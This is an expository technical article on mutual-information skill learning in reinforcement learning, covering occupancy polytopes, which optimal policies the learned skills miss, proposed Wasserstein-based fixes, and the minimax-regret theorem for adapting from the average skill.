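# Mutual-information skills as starting points for unknown rewards: the minimax-regret theorem, its limits, and the reward robustness of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

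## Policies as points and rewards as directions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to what happens, such as one point for reaching a door and zero otherwise. Usually the designer chooses the reward before training, so a new task requires new training. In reward-free pretraining, the agent first practises in the environment without a reward, and the designer specifies one afterwards.

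The motive for pretraining without rewards is mostly practical. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli et al., 2026) starts from the problem of sparse rewards, where an agent gets no informative signal until it first reaches its goal, so its initial behaviour matters a great deal. Pretraining can produce data, a way of representing observations, a model of how the environment responds, or policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Mutual-information skill learning (MISL) produces a collection of policies, called skills, and trains them so that an observer could easily tell which one the agent is following from the states it visits.

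Such a collection may already contain the best policy for whatever reward turns up or, if it doesn't, may still be a good place to start learning. Research on pretraining pursues both aims. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies "zero-shot" reinforcement learning, where the agent must supply an optimal policy as soon as it learns the reward, without further training. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, considers ranges of tasks too broad for zero-shot learning and wants pretraining that also gives a strong initialization for longer fine-tuning.

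*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that the skills learned by mutual-information skill learning (MISL) leave out the optimal policies for many rewards. It also proves that, for one idealized way of adapting, the average of those skills is the best starting point against the worst possible reward. Both proofs represent every policy as a point and every reward as a direction.

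### From a policy to a point

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An ordinary MDP also has a reward. A rewardless MDP omits it, and is the natural model when the goal is unknown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use it to study optimal behaviour across many possible goals. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to study agents that optimize a reward slightly different from the intended one. From here on, the sets of states and actions are finite.

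A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

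With γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes them add up to 1, so an occupancy is a probability distribution over states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as the distribution of the state in which the agent stops, if the agent stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the agent takes nine steps on average before stopping.

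For example, suppose there are two rooms, X and Y, and an agent that starts in X can stay or switch rooms at each step. If it always stays, its occupancy is (1, 0). If it switches at once and then stays in Y, it is in X only at time 0, so with γ = 0.9 its occupancy is (0.1, 0.9).

Some papers, including those by Turner et al. and Karwowski et al., omit the factor 1 − γ, so their occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ). This scales every policy's occupancies by the same factor, so comparisons between policies don't change.

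### From a reward to a direction

A reward r assigns a number r(s) to each state. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, here multiplied by 1 − γ to match the occupancy. Collecting the terms state by state instead of moment by moment gives

return = Σₛ ρ(s) × r(s),

the inner product of two lists of numbers. The order in which the agent visited the states has dropped out. Two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every state reward, however different their individual runs look. Rewards that also depend on actions fit the same scheme, as Eysenbach and colleagues note, if the description of a state includes the previous action.

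Return is thus linear in the occupancy, and a reward acts as a direction in the space of occupancies. The policy whose point lies furthest in that direction has the highest return. Doubling every reward does not change the ranking of policies. Neither does adding a constant to every state's reward, because each policy's occupancies add up to 1, so every return rises by that constant.

In the running example, the agent makes one decision. From a start state, it takes one of three actions, moves to one of three states, and stays there. The environment determines, partly by chance, where each action leads. Policies A, B and C each take one of these actions.

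| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.055 |

The count leaves out the start state because every policy spends the same share, 1 − γ, there at time 0. Dropping that share from the occupancy and dividing the rest by γ gives the landing probabilities in the table. Turner and colleagues make the same correction in their measure of an agent's power, for the same reason. Including the start state would multiply every difference in return, and every divergence of the kind defined below, by γ.

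The reward (0, 0, 1) gives one point in state 3 and nothing elsewhere. C is the best available policy for this reward, even though it looks like a compromise between A and B. It earns 0.2, while A and B earn 0.1 each. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), A is best and earns 0.9, while C earns 0.4 and B earns nothing.

Regret is the best achievable return for a reward minus the return the agent obtains. Running A under the reward (0, 0, 1) gives a regret of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and running C under (1, 0, 0) gives a regret of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. Doubling the reward doubles the regret, although it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

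### Measuring spread and distance

MISL trains without a reward, so its objective must depend only on the occupancies. The objective uses three quantities from information theory, all measured in nats because the logarithms are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H(ρ) = −Σₛ ρ(s) ln ρ(s). It is zero when one state has all the probability and largest when the distribution is uniform. With three states, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.099. Policy C comes close at 1.055, while policy A has only 0.325. These values measure the entropy of where the agent ends up, whereas maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, discussed later, rewards randomness in the choice of actions. The two entropies can be very different. Policy C always takes the same action, so its action entropy is zero and all of its spread over states comes from the environment.

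The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(ρ ‖ σ) = Σₛ ρ(s) ln( ρ(s) / σ(s) ).

If the states come from ρ, the KL divergence from ρ to σ is the average weight of evidence that one observed state gives for ρ over σ. From A to C it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.661. From C to A it is infinite, because C visits state 2 with probability 0.4 and A never does, so a single visit to state 2 rules out A. The order of the arguments therefore matters, and the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. When the second distribution is uniform, the divergence is the entropy of the uniform distribution minus the entropy of the first. From C to the uniform distribution, it is 1.099 − 1.055, or about 0.044. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses this link to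 entropy for action probabilities.

Mutual information combines the two ideas. Let the agent draw a label z with probability p(z) and run the policy that belongs to it. Write ρ(s | z) for the occupancy of that policy, and ρ̄ for the average occupancy over all the labels. The mutual information between label and state is

I(S; Z) = Σ_z p(z) × KL( ρ(· | z) ‖ ρ̄ ),

the average divergence of the policies from their own average. It measures how much a visited state reveals about the label. Suppose that the agent runs A or B on the toss of a fair coin. The average occupancy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), each policy diverges from it by 0.9 × ln 2, and the mutual information is 0.624 nats, or exactly 0.9 bits. The number has a plain reading. Nine times in ten the agent lands in state 1 or state 2 and gives the coin away, which is worth one bit. One time in ten it lands in state 3, which is equally likely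 under both policies and so worth nothing.

In practice, MISL trains a neural network that takes the label as an extra input. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a simpler model in which every possible policy already has a label, and training only sets each policy's probability to maximise the mutual information. In that model, a skill is a policy that ends up with positive probability. The next section identifies these policies. The average occupancy of the skills, called the centre, is the starting point in the minimax theorem.

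### The reachable set

Some distributions over states are not the occupancy of any policy. In the running example, no policy can spend all its time in state 3, because no action leads there with probability above 0.2. The reachable set is the set of occupancies that policies can produce, and the whole argument depends on its shape.

To describe it, count actions as well as states for a moment. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in s and takes a. An agent that is in state s′ either started there or arrived by a transition, so any real policy satisfies, for every state s′,

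Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a), with every ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

These are the Bellman flow constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as a form of conservation, in which the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves. The constraints already imply that the shares sum to 1, because adding up the equations over all s′ gives total = (1 − γ) + γ × total, and the only solution is total = 1.

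We can check the equations on the running example. The agent never returns to the start state, so that state's share of discounted visits is 1 − γ. State 1 receives visits from the start state and from itself, and solving its equation gives γ × (0.9 × π(A) + 0.4 × π(C)), where π(A) and π(C) are the probabilities of taking those actions at the start. Following the earlier convention of dividing by γ, we get 0.9 for policy A and 0.4 for policy C.

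Some policy produces every solution of the constraints. Given a solution ρ, the policy is π(a | s) = ρ(s, a)/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the sum of ρ(s, a) over actions, and it can choose actions freely in states with ρ(s) = 0. With this policy fixed, the flow constraints become linear equations in the state shares alone, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. The policy's occupancy and the original ρ both satisfy these equations, so the two are equal.

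The linear equations and inequalities define a shape with flat faces, which is bounded because all the shares lie between 0 and 1. This shape is a convex polytope, the generalization of a convex polygon to any number of dimensions. Summing over actions to recover the state shares gives another convex polytope. In the running example, the reachable set is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and in the two rooms it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.9). The reachable set depends on where the agent begins, so Ji and colleagues define one polytope for each start state.

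### Mixtures

Convexity means that any weighted average of reachable occupancies is also reachable. For example, if an agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode and runs one policy on heads and another on tails, its overall occupancy is the average of the two policies' occupancies. But the agent must remember the coin toss, so its actions depend on more than the current state, and its behavior is not a policy in the sense defined above.

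An ordinary policy can do the same job. Suppose that the first policy gets weight λ and the second 1 − λ. The right recipe, which Eysenbach and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, uses a different weight in each state:

π(a | s) = λ(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − λ(s)) π₂(a | s), where λ(s) = λρ₁(s) / ( λρ₁(s) + (1 − λ)ρ₂(s) ).

The weight λ(s) is the probability that the coin chose the first policy, given that the agent is now in s. To prove the formula, we use the fact that the average of two solutions of the flow constraints is also a solution. The ratio ρ(s, a)/ρ(s) for that average gives the formula.

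The two rooms show why the weight has to vary. An equal mixture of "always stay in X" and "go to Y and stay there" has occupancy (0.55, 0.45). If the agent instead tossed a fair coin at every step to decide whether to leave X, its occupancy there would be only 0.18. The formula gives λ(X) = 0.5/0.55, about 0.91, so the agent in X should stay with probability 0.91. Its occupancy of X is then 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.909) = 0.55, which matches the mixture. The weight on staying is high because an agent found in X is much more likely to be running the policy that stays there.

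Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved a far more general version. Any policy, even one that depends on the whole history of the episode, has a counterpart that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy. This always holds with discounting, but without discounting the occupancy must satisfy a finiteness condition. Laroche et al. also stress that the two policies can produce different individual runs. The coin-tossing agent either never leaves X or leaves immediately, while its counterpart leaves at a random time. This difference doesn't affect expected return, but it would matter to a method that learns from whole trajectories.

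Occupancies also make the best policy easier to compute. In the two rooms, an agent that stays with probability p spends a share 0.1/(1 − 0.9p) of its time in X, so its return is nonlinear in p. In general, return is a non-convex function of a policy's parameters. But it is linear in the occupancies, which form a set with flat faces, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem.

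### Optimal policies sit at the corners

A vertex, or corner, of the reachable set is a point that is not a mixture of two other points in the set. Every other occupancy in the set is a mixture, or weighted average, of vertices. Its return is the same weighted average of their returns, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Every reward therefore has an optimal policy at a vertex, though other policies may be optimal too. For example, under the reward (1, 1, 0), A and B both have a return of 0.9, and so does every mixture of them.

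Conversely, for every vertex there is a reward under which it scores strictly higher than every other point. The strictness matters because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The mixtures of the other vertices form a closed convex set that does not contain this vertex, so the strong separation theorem of convex analysis gives a flat boundary between the vertex and the set. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the vertex, is the required reward.

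In the running example, every mixture of A and B has 0.1 on state 3. C has 0.2 there, so it cannot be such a mixture, and it is a vertex. The line where state 3 has a share of, say, 0.15 separates C from these mixtures, and the reward (0, 0, 1) is perpendicular to that line.

C is best only for a narrow range of rewards, though. If state 2 is worth nothing and state 1 has positive value, C beats A only when state 3 is worth more than five times as much as state 1. At (1, 0, 5), both earn 1.4. Scaling a reward up or adding a constant to it doesn't change how the policies rank, so in this example only the reward's angle in the plane of the triangle matters. A and B are each optimal for about 169 of the 360 degrees, and C for about 22. If the three rewards were drawn independently from the same normal distribution, C would be the best policy about 6% of the time.

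### How many corners

Every vertex of the reachable set is the occupancy of some deterministic policy, because mixtures of deterministic policies fill the whole polytope, as Karwowski and colleagues and others have shown. A deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| such policies and there can be up to that many vertices. With 4 actions and 10 states, there can be up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Eysenbach and colleagues use this bound to argue that no small collection of skills can cover every vertex.

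The number of deterministic policies is only an upper bound on the number of vertices, and small environments fall well short of it. The two rooms have 2 × 2 = 4 deterministic policies, but their set of occupancies is a line segment, which has only two vertices. One of the missing vertices is explained by an agent that always stays in X. It never uses its plan for Y, so two different policies give the same occupancy. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) traces a drop in the number of vertices to unreachable states of this kind in problems with a fixed time limit.

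The other missing policy alternates between the rooms forever. With γ = 0.9 its occupancy is (0.526, 0.474), strictly between the two ends. It does worse than staying in X if X is worth more than Y, and worse than moving to Y and staying there if Y is worth more. Turner and colleagues use the same pattern to illustrate dominated behaviour, their term for behaviour that is not uniquely optimal for any reward on states.

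This loss comes from counting only states. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that when actions are counted too, the vertices are exactly the occupancies of the deterministic policies. In the two-room example, the set of state-action occupancies is a triangle with alternation at its third corner, and a reward for switching rooms makes alternation the best policy. Summing over actions flattens the triangle into a segment and puts the third corner in the middle. The reduction is larger in the running example, which has four states including the start and three actions in each, so there can be at most 3⁴ = 81 vertices. Only A, B and C remain because actions make no difference after the landing.

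To include an optimal policy for every state reward, a collection therefore needs one policy at each vertex and no others. Eysenbach and colleagues call finding the smallest such collection the vertex discovery problem, and they knew of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly. In the running example, the smallest such collection is A, B and C.

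## Which optimal policies the skills include and which they miss

In the running example, mutual-information training keeps A and B and gives C zero probability, so the agent has no optimal skill for the reward (0, 0, 1). To prove that such gaps arise in general, Eysenbach and colleagues work out where the skills lie relative to their average.

### What training maximizes

The outcome of training a real network is hard to analyse because any change to the parameters alters every policy at once. Eysenbach and colleagues use a simpler model, in which the policies are fixed and training chooses only their probabilities p(z). Training then maximizes the average KL divergence of the policies' occupancies from their average occupancy ρ̄.

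Policies far from ρ̄ contribute most to this objective. But giving one of them more probability moves ρ̄ closer to it.

This model favors MISL by assuming that the network can run every policy and that one skill never constrains another. The 2021 paper acknowledges that a real network may be unable to produce some occupancies, which would leave holes in the reachable set. The results below assume that training fully succeeds.

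One identity does most of the work in the proofs. For any distribution σ over states,

Σ_z p(z) × KL( ρ(· | z) ‖ σ ) = I(S; Z) + KL( ρ̄ ‖ σ ).

We can derive it by splitting ln(ρ(s | z)/σ(s)) into ln(ρ(s | z)/ρ̄(s)) + ln(ρ̄(s)/σ(s)) and averaging both parts over labels and states. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the policies are closer on average to ρ̄ than to any other distribution.

### Every skill lies at a vertex

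Suppose training gave positive probability to a policy whose occupancy is not a vertex of the reachable set. That occupancy is a mixture of vertices. Dividing the policy's probability among policies at those vertices, in the proportions of the mixture, leaves the average occupancy ρ̄ unchanged. Because the KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument, the mixture diverges less from ρ̄ than its parts do on average. The division therefore increases the mutual information, so the original probabilities were not optimal.

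So every skill lies at a vertex and is optimal for at least one reward. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that this argument needs strict convexity, which the 2021 proof does not state.

### All skills are equally far from the average

When mutual information is at its maximum, I*, every skill has a divergence of exactly I* from the average occupancy, and no policy has a larger divergence. Eysenbach and colleagues derive this from the general conditions for a constrained optimum, but the identity gives a more direct proof.

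Start from the optimal probabilities and pick any policy x. Give x a small extra probability ε and scale everything else down by 1 − ε. Call the new average σ. The new mutual information is

(1 − ε) × (average divergence of the old skills from σ) + ε × KL( ρ(· | x) ‖ σ ).

The first bracket equals I* + KL(ρ̄ ‖ σ) by the identity, so it is at least I*. The whole sum is at most I*, because I* is the maximum, so KL(ρ(· | x) ‖ σ) is at most I*. As ε shrinks to zero, σ approaches ρ̄, so KL(ρ(· | x) ‖ ρ̄) is also at most I*. The weighted average of the skills' divergences from ρ̄ is I*. Since none of them exceeds I*, they all equal I*.

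The converse also holds, which gives a test for optimality. Suppose that under probabilities p every skill lies at the same divergence d from the average ρ̄, and no policy lies farther. The mutual information is then d. For any other probabilities q, by the identity with σ = ρ̄, the mutual information is at most the average divergence from ρ̄ under q, which is at most d. So p is optimal.

No policy can be infinitely far from the centre, so the centre puts some probability on every state that any policy can reach. Together, the skills therefore visit every reachable state, though they may not include the best way of reaching it. The centre is also unique. If p and q are both optimal, the skills of q have an average divergence from the centre of p equal to I* plus the divergence between the two centres. That average cannot exceed I*, so the two centres are the same.

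### Why training drops C

The test settles the running example. With probability 1/2 each on A and B, the average occupancy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

| Policy | Occupancy | Divergence from the average (nats) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.624 | 1/2 |
| B | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.624 | 1/2 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.044 | 0 |

A and B are equally far from the average and C is nearer, so these probabilities are optimal. Every optimal solution has the same average, so none includes C. Moving a tenth of the probability to C would lower the mutual information from 0.624 to 0.565 nats.

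The skills leave out C because seeing one visited state gives an observer almost no evidence that the policy was C and not a coin toss between A and B. But C spends twice as much time in state 3 as either skill, so under the reward (0, 0, 1) the best skill earns only half the optimum.

This gap rarely matters, because C is the best policy for only about 6% of random reward directions. But a small change to the environment can make the gap much larger. If C is replaced by a policy C′ with occupancy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the divergence of C′ from the average of A and B is 0.511 nats, still below 0.624, so training drops C′ as well. Yet C′ is the best policy for about 75 of the 360 degrees, or 21% of directions, and under the reward (0, 0, 1) the best skill earns only a fifth of the optimum. How much the skills miss therefore depends on the environment, although Ji and colleagues prove a lower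 bound on the best skill's average return when rewards are random.

At the other extreme, the skills include an optimal policy for every reward if the agent can reach every distribution over states, for example because each state has an action that leads there with certainty. The vertices are then the |S| occupancies that put all their probability on one state. If these vertices have equal probabilities, their average is uniform and each lies at a divergence of ln |S| from it. No other probabilities give a uniform average, so training keeps all |S| vertices.

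### How many skills there can be

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training produces at most |S| distinct skills if the vertices are not "concyclic". In the plane, three points determine a circle, and a fourth point lies on it only by coincidence. The condition rules out the analogous coincidence for the KL divergence.

To make this exact, say that a vertex v lies on the KL circle with centre σ and radius d if KL(v ‖ σ) = d. The entries of v add up to 1, so we can rewrite this equation as

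Σₛ v(s) × u(s) = H(v), where u(s) = −ln σ(s) − d.

Each vertex on the circle gives one linear equation in the |S| unknowns u(s). In general, |S| vertices determine the unknowns, and another vertex would lie on the same circle only by chance. The vertices are not concyclic if no KL circle passes through more than |S| of them. By the equal-distance result, all the skills lie on one circle around the centre, so under this condition there are at most |S| skills.

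Information theory has an older result of this kind. A noisy channel turns an input symbol into a random output symbol, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between the two over all ways of choosing the inputs. If policies are the inputs and states are the outputs, finding the capacity is the MISL problem. *Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) states Robert Gallager's classical theorem that a choice of inputs achieves capacity exactly when every input in use has the same divergence from the average output and no other input has a larger one. *Minoration via Mixed Volumes and Cover's Problem for General Channels* (2020) notes that this average output is unique, as the centre is.

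Gallager's condition implies that a channel can reach capacity with no more inputs than it has outputs. The centre is a mixture of the skills' occupancies, which lie in a space of |S| − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem it is also a mixture of at most |S| of them. If we keep only those skills, with the new weights, the centre stays the same and each remaining skill is still I* away from it, so the mutual information is still I*.

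This argument doesn't need the concyclic condition, but it proves less. It shows that |S| skills are always enough, whereas under the 2021 result training cannot end with more than |S|. The difference matters in symmetric environments. Suppose that each of six actions leads to three states with a different ordering of the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reachable set is a hexagon, and all six vertices lie 0.201 nats from the uniform distribution. Training can give each vertex probability 1/6, covering them all. It can also keep only (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which have the same average and the same mutual information, and therefore the same MISL objective. By symmetry, those three policies are optimal for only half of all reward directions.

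There are often far fewer skills than states. *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) studies a channel whose input is the bias of a coin and whose output is the number of heads in n tosses. This channel has n + 1 possible outputs, but the best choice of inputs uses at most about n/2 biases and at least on the order of √(n log log n). Training also cannot concentrate too heavily on one skill, because every input of a capacity-achieving distribution has a probability below 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 (*No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e*, 2012).

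Because the number of distinct skills is limited, extra labels produce copies if training succeeds, though designers often give the network many labels, or a continuous range of them, in the hope of learning more skills. Yang and colleagues give an example with three states, five vertices and four labels that must all be equally likely. Maximizing mutual information in this example puts two labels on each of two vertices, although four vertices lie on the circle.

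### The incompleteness theorem

There can be up to |A|^|S| vertices, but MISL learns at most |S| skills if the vertices are not concyclic. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that MISL does not, in general, recover all optimal policies, and so does not solve the vertex discovery problem.

The limit of |S| skills only partly explains why some optimal policies are missed. The running example has three states and three vertices, so the limit would allow C to be included, but training still leaves it out. A policy can be optimal for some rewards and still lie closer to the centre than the skills do, in which case adding more labels will not recover it.

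The paper also illustrates the result with simulations of three-state environments whose dynamics were drawn at random. It solves for the best probabilities in each environment and plots the skills. Training kept three skills in some environments and only two in one. The skills lay on a common KL circle, as the proof requires. The plots confirm the geometry, but they don't estimate how often training misses a vertex or for what share of rewards a missed vertex matters.

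### Two remedies that fail

Maximizing the mutual information between the label and the state-action pair allows up to |S| × |A| skills, by the same counting argument, but may not cover more vertices of the reachable set. These skills are vertices of the larger set of state-action occupancies, and many of those vertices end up inside the reachable set once we sum over actions. In a numerical example from Eysenbach and colleagues with three states and four actions, the reachable set has six vertices. Training with actions covers three of them, as many as training on states alone.

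Including actions helps in the running example, where only C takes the third action at the start. If no skill took that action, C would be infinitely far from the centre, which the equal-distance result rules out, so training must keep a policy that takes it. In general, this objective ensures that some skill takes each available action in each reachable state, but an optimal policy may need a combination of choices that no single skill makes.

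The other remedy, which doesn't use mutual information, is to train an optimal policy for each state-action pair, with a reward of one point whenever the agent takes that action in that state. In the running example this finds C, because a reward for being in state 3 makes C the best policy. The 2021 paper shows that this remedy can fail in other environments. In an environment with three states, two actions and deterministic moves, suppose the actual reward is one point for being in state 1 or state 2. An optimal policy stays in whichever of the two the agent occupies. Each policy from the remedy is trained to repeat one particular transition, so none is optimal for the actual reward.

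### Choosing among equally good solutions

Yang and colleagues propose three changes to MISL: a measure called LSEPIN and two objectives that replace the KL divergence. They study an agent that starts from one of its skills, whereas the minimax theorem concerns an agent that starts from the average of its skills. They define the worst-case adaptation cost as the KL divergence from the closest skill to the optimal occupancy, for the reward that makes this divergence largest. In the running example, this cost is 0.661 nats, the divergence from A or B to C.

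LSEPIN ("least separability and informativeness") scores a collection of skills. For each skill z, it measures the mutual information between the visited state and whether the label is z. The collection's score is the smallest of these values, so one skill that is hard to tell from the rest lowers it.

The main theorem about LSEPIN compares MISL solutions that have at most |S| skills and share a skill z. If z is more informative in one solution, it also has a higher probability there. When z is the skill farthest from the optimal occupancy for a reward, the average divergence from the skills to that occupancy is still the same in every solution, by the identity. A higher probability makes z account for more of this average, so the other skills must be closer on average, and the closest of them is at least as close as their average.

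This reasoning shows that an upper bound on the adaptation cost falls, which does not prove the theorem's claim that the cost itself falls. To connect LSEPIN with the worst case over all rewards, the paper also assumes that there are many states and that the optimal occupancies lie far from the centre (equally far, in the formal version).

A more basic limitation is that LSEPIN can help choose between MISL solutions only if there are several, and the running example has just one. Several exist only when the vertices on the circle can produce the same centre in more than one way, as in the hexagon. Comparing their LSEPIN can be misleading if the collections differ in size. In the hexagon, the solution with three skills has an LSEPIN of 0.100 and an adaptation cost of 0.208, while the one with all six has an LSEPIN of 0.040 and an adaptation cost of zero. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison,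 since six skills exceed |S|, but a designer who used LSEPIN to decide how many skills to keep would reject the complete collection.

Yang and colleagues state that MISL with LSEPIN still cannot find vertices that lie closer to the centre than the skills do.

### Replacing the KL divergence

To reach those vertices, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between states. The designer sets the cost of moving a unit of probability from any state to any other. If every move costs 1, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The distance is then 0.9 between A and B, and 0.5 between C and either of them.

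Putting the Wasserstein distance into the MISL objective would still miss some vertices, because training would again keep only those farthest from the average. The WSEP objective ("Wasserstein separability") instead sums the distances between all ordered pairs of skills. In the paper's example, three actions lead to the occupancies (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). MISL keeps only the first two. With three skills, WSEP is 2.8 for a collection containing all three vertices and 2.4 for one that repeats either of the first two and omits the third, so maximizing WSEP finds all three.

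The running example gives the same result with three skills, where the collection A, B, C scores 3.8 and A, A, B scores 3.6. With four skills, two copies each of A and B score 7.2, while the best collection that includes C scores 6.6, so adding the fourth skill makes training lose vertex C. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that WSEP can miss some vertices and duplicate others, and they describe a four-state case in which it does.

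The proof that all WSEP skills lie at vertices needs correcting because it assumes a strictly convex distance. With finitely many states, the distance WSEP uses, the least transport cost, is the optimal value of a linear program. It is piecewise linear in each distribution, so it is never strictly convex. It is still convex, so some optimal set of skills consists entirely of vertices, though other sets may be equally good.

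The second correction removes an extra factor from a bound on the average distance from each missed vertex to its closest skill. The printed bound multiplies WSEP by the number of skills minus one, but the proof does not produce this factor. For example, there may be four states, each at distance 1 from the others, with all state distributions reachable and three skills at different vertices. The missed vertex is then at distance 1 from each skill, but the printed bound is −1. Without the extra factor, the bound is 1, which is correct.

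### Finding every vertex, and the price

The paper's strongest result concerns PWSEP ("projected WSEP"), which learns policies one at a time. Each new policy maximizes its Wasserstein distance to the nearest mixture of the policies already learned. Yang and colleagues prove that this finds every vertex, with exactly one policy for each.

The proof needs only convexity. The distance from a point to the set of mixtures of the learned policies is a convex function of the point, so its maximum over the polytope is reached at a vertex. If some vertex has not been learned, it is not a mixture of the learned policies, so its distance is positive and the maximum is positive too. The vertex at the maximum must be new because every learned policy has distance zero. If several points tie for the maximum, the algorithm must choose a vertex among them, and the paper describes a way to do this.

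In the running example, once the search has found A, it adds B, at a distance of 0.9. C comes third because it is 0.1 from the nearest mixture of A and B, and nothing else is outside those mixtures. After that, every distance is zero and the search stops. The KL divergence would not work as the distance here, because it becomes infinite whenever a new policy visits a state that the earlier policies never reach.

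PWSEP therefore solves the vertex discovery problem in principle. Yang and colleagues credit an earlier algorithm, SFOLS (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022), with finding every vertex, but argue that it may also learn policies on the edges and faces of the reachable set, which a complete collection doesn't need.

The main drawback of finding every vertex is the computation required. PWSEP trains one policy per vertex, and the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of states. Each round also maximizes a convex function, which can have many local maxima, whereas finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear program. If a round stops at a local maximum, the guarantee no longer applies.

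The designer must also choose the transport costs before training. Physical distance is a natural choice for a robot moving around a room, but Yang and colleagues note that choosing well in other environments may require considerable prior knowledge. When the method is carried out exactly, any positive costs lead to the same complete collection. The choice matters when the designer can train only a few policies, because the costs then determine which vertices the agent finds first.

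## Why the average of the skills is the best starting point against the worst reward

Under the reward (0, 0, 1), an agent that must pick one of its skills earns only half the optimum, because training dropped policy C. An agent that can keep learning can instead start from the average of its skills and change its behaviour from there. Theorem 4.1, the main result of Eysenbach and colleagues, shows that this average is the starting point that keeps the penalty for adapting lowest under the worst possible reward.

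### A game in three moves

We can state the theorem as a game between the agent and an adversary.

1. The agent fixes a reachable occupancy ρ as its starting point, without knowing the reward.
2. The adversary sees ρ and picks a reward r, which can be any list of real numbers, one per state.
3. The agent sees r, moves to a reachable occupancy q, and pays the adaptation cost: its regret under r plus KL(q ‖ ρ).

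The agent tries to minimize the loss and the adversary tries to maximize it. If both play optimally, the loss is I*, the largest mutual information that training can reach, and the agent's best first move is the centre ρ̄. To start there, the agent draws a skill from the trained distribution and runs it.

Suppose the agent starts at the centre of the running example, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the adversary picks the reward (0, 0, 3). If the agent stays there, the divergence is zero but the regret is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If it moves to C, the regret is zero and the divergence is 0.044, which is the lowest sum of regret and divergence it can achieve.

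Under the much weaker reward (0, 0, 0.1), moving all the way to C is no longer worthwhile. Staying put gives a loss of 0.01. The response with the smallest loss, 0.0095, raises the share of state 3 from 0.1 to about 0.109.

So the size of the reward matters in this game, although it doesn't change how policies rank. The theorem assumes a KL-divergence penalty for learning new behaviour, and its proof does not establish whether that penalty is realistic.

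### The redundancy-capacity theorem

The proof relies on an older result from information theory, called the redundancy-capacity theorem:

max over p of I(S; Z) = min over σ of max over z of KL( ρ(· | z) ‖ σ ).

On the left, p is the probability of each policy and is set during training. On the right, σ is a distribution over states, and z is the policy farthest from it. Maximizing mutual information is therefore the same problem as finding the state distribution whose farthest policy is as close as possible.

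What we know about the skills already proves this. No policy lies farther than I* from the centre, so the right-hand side is at most I*. For any other σ, the skills' average divergence from σ is I* + KL(ρ̄ ‖ σ), by the identity used to analyse the skills. The farthest policy is at least as far away as the average, so

max over z of KL( ρ(· | z) ‖ σ ) ≥ I* + KL( ρ̄ ‖ σ ).

The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore I*, and only the centre, ρ̄, attains it. By the inequality, starting at σ instead raises the worst case by at least KL(ρ̄ ‖ σ).

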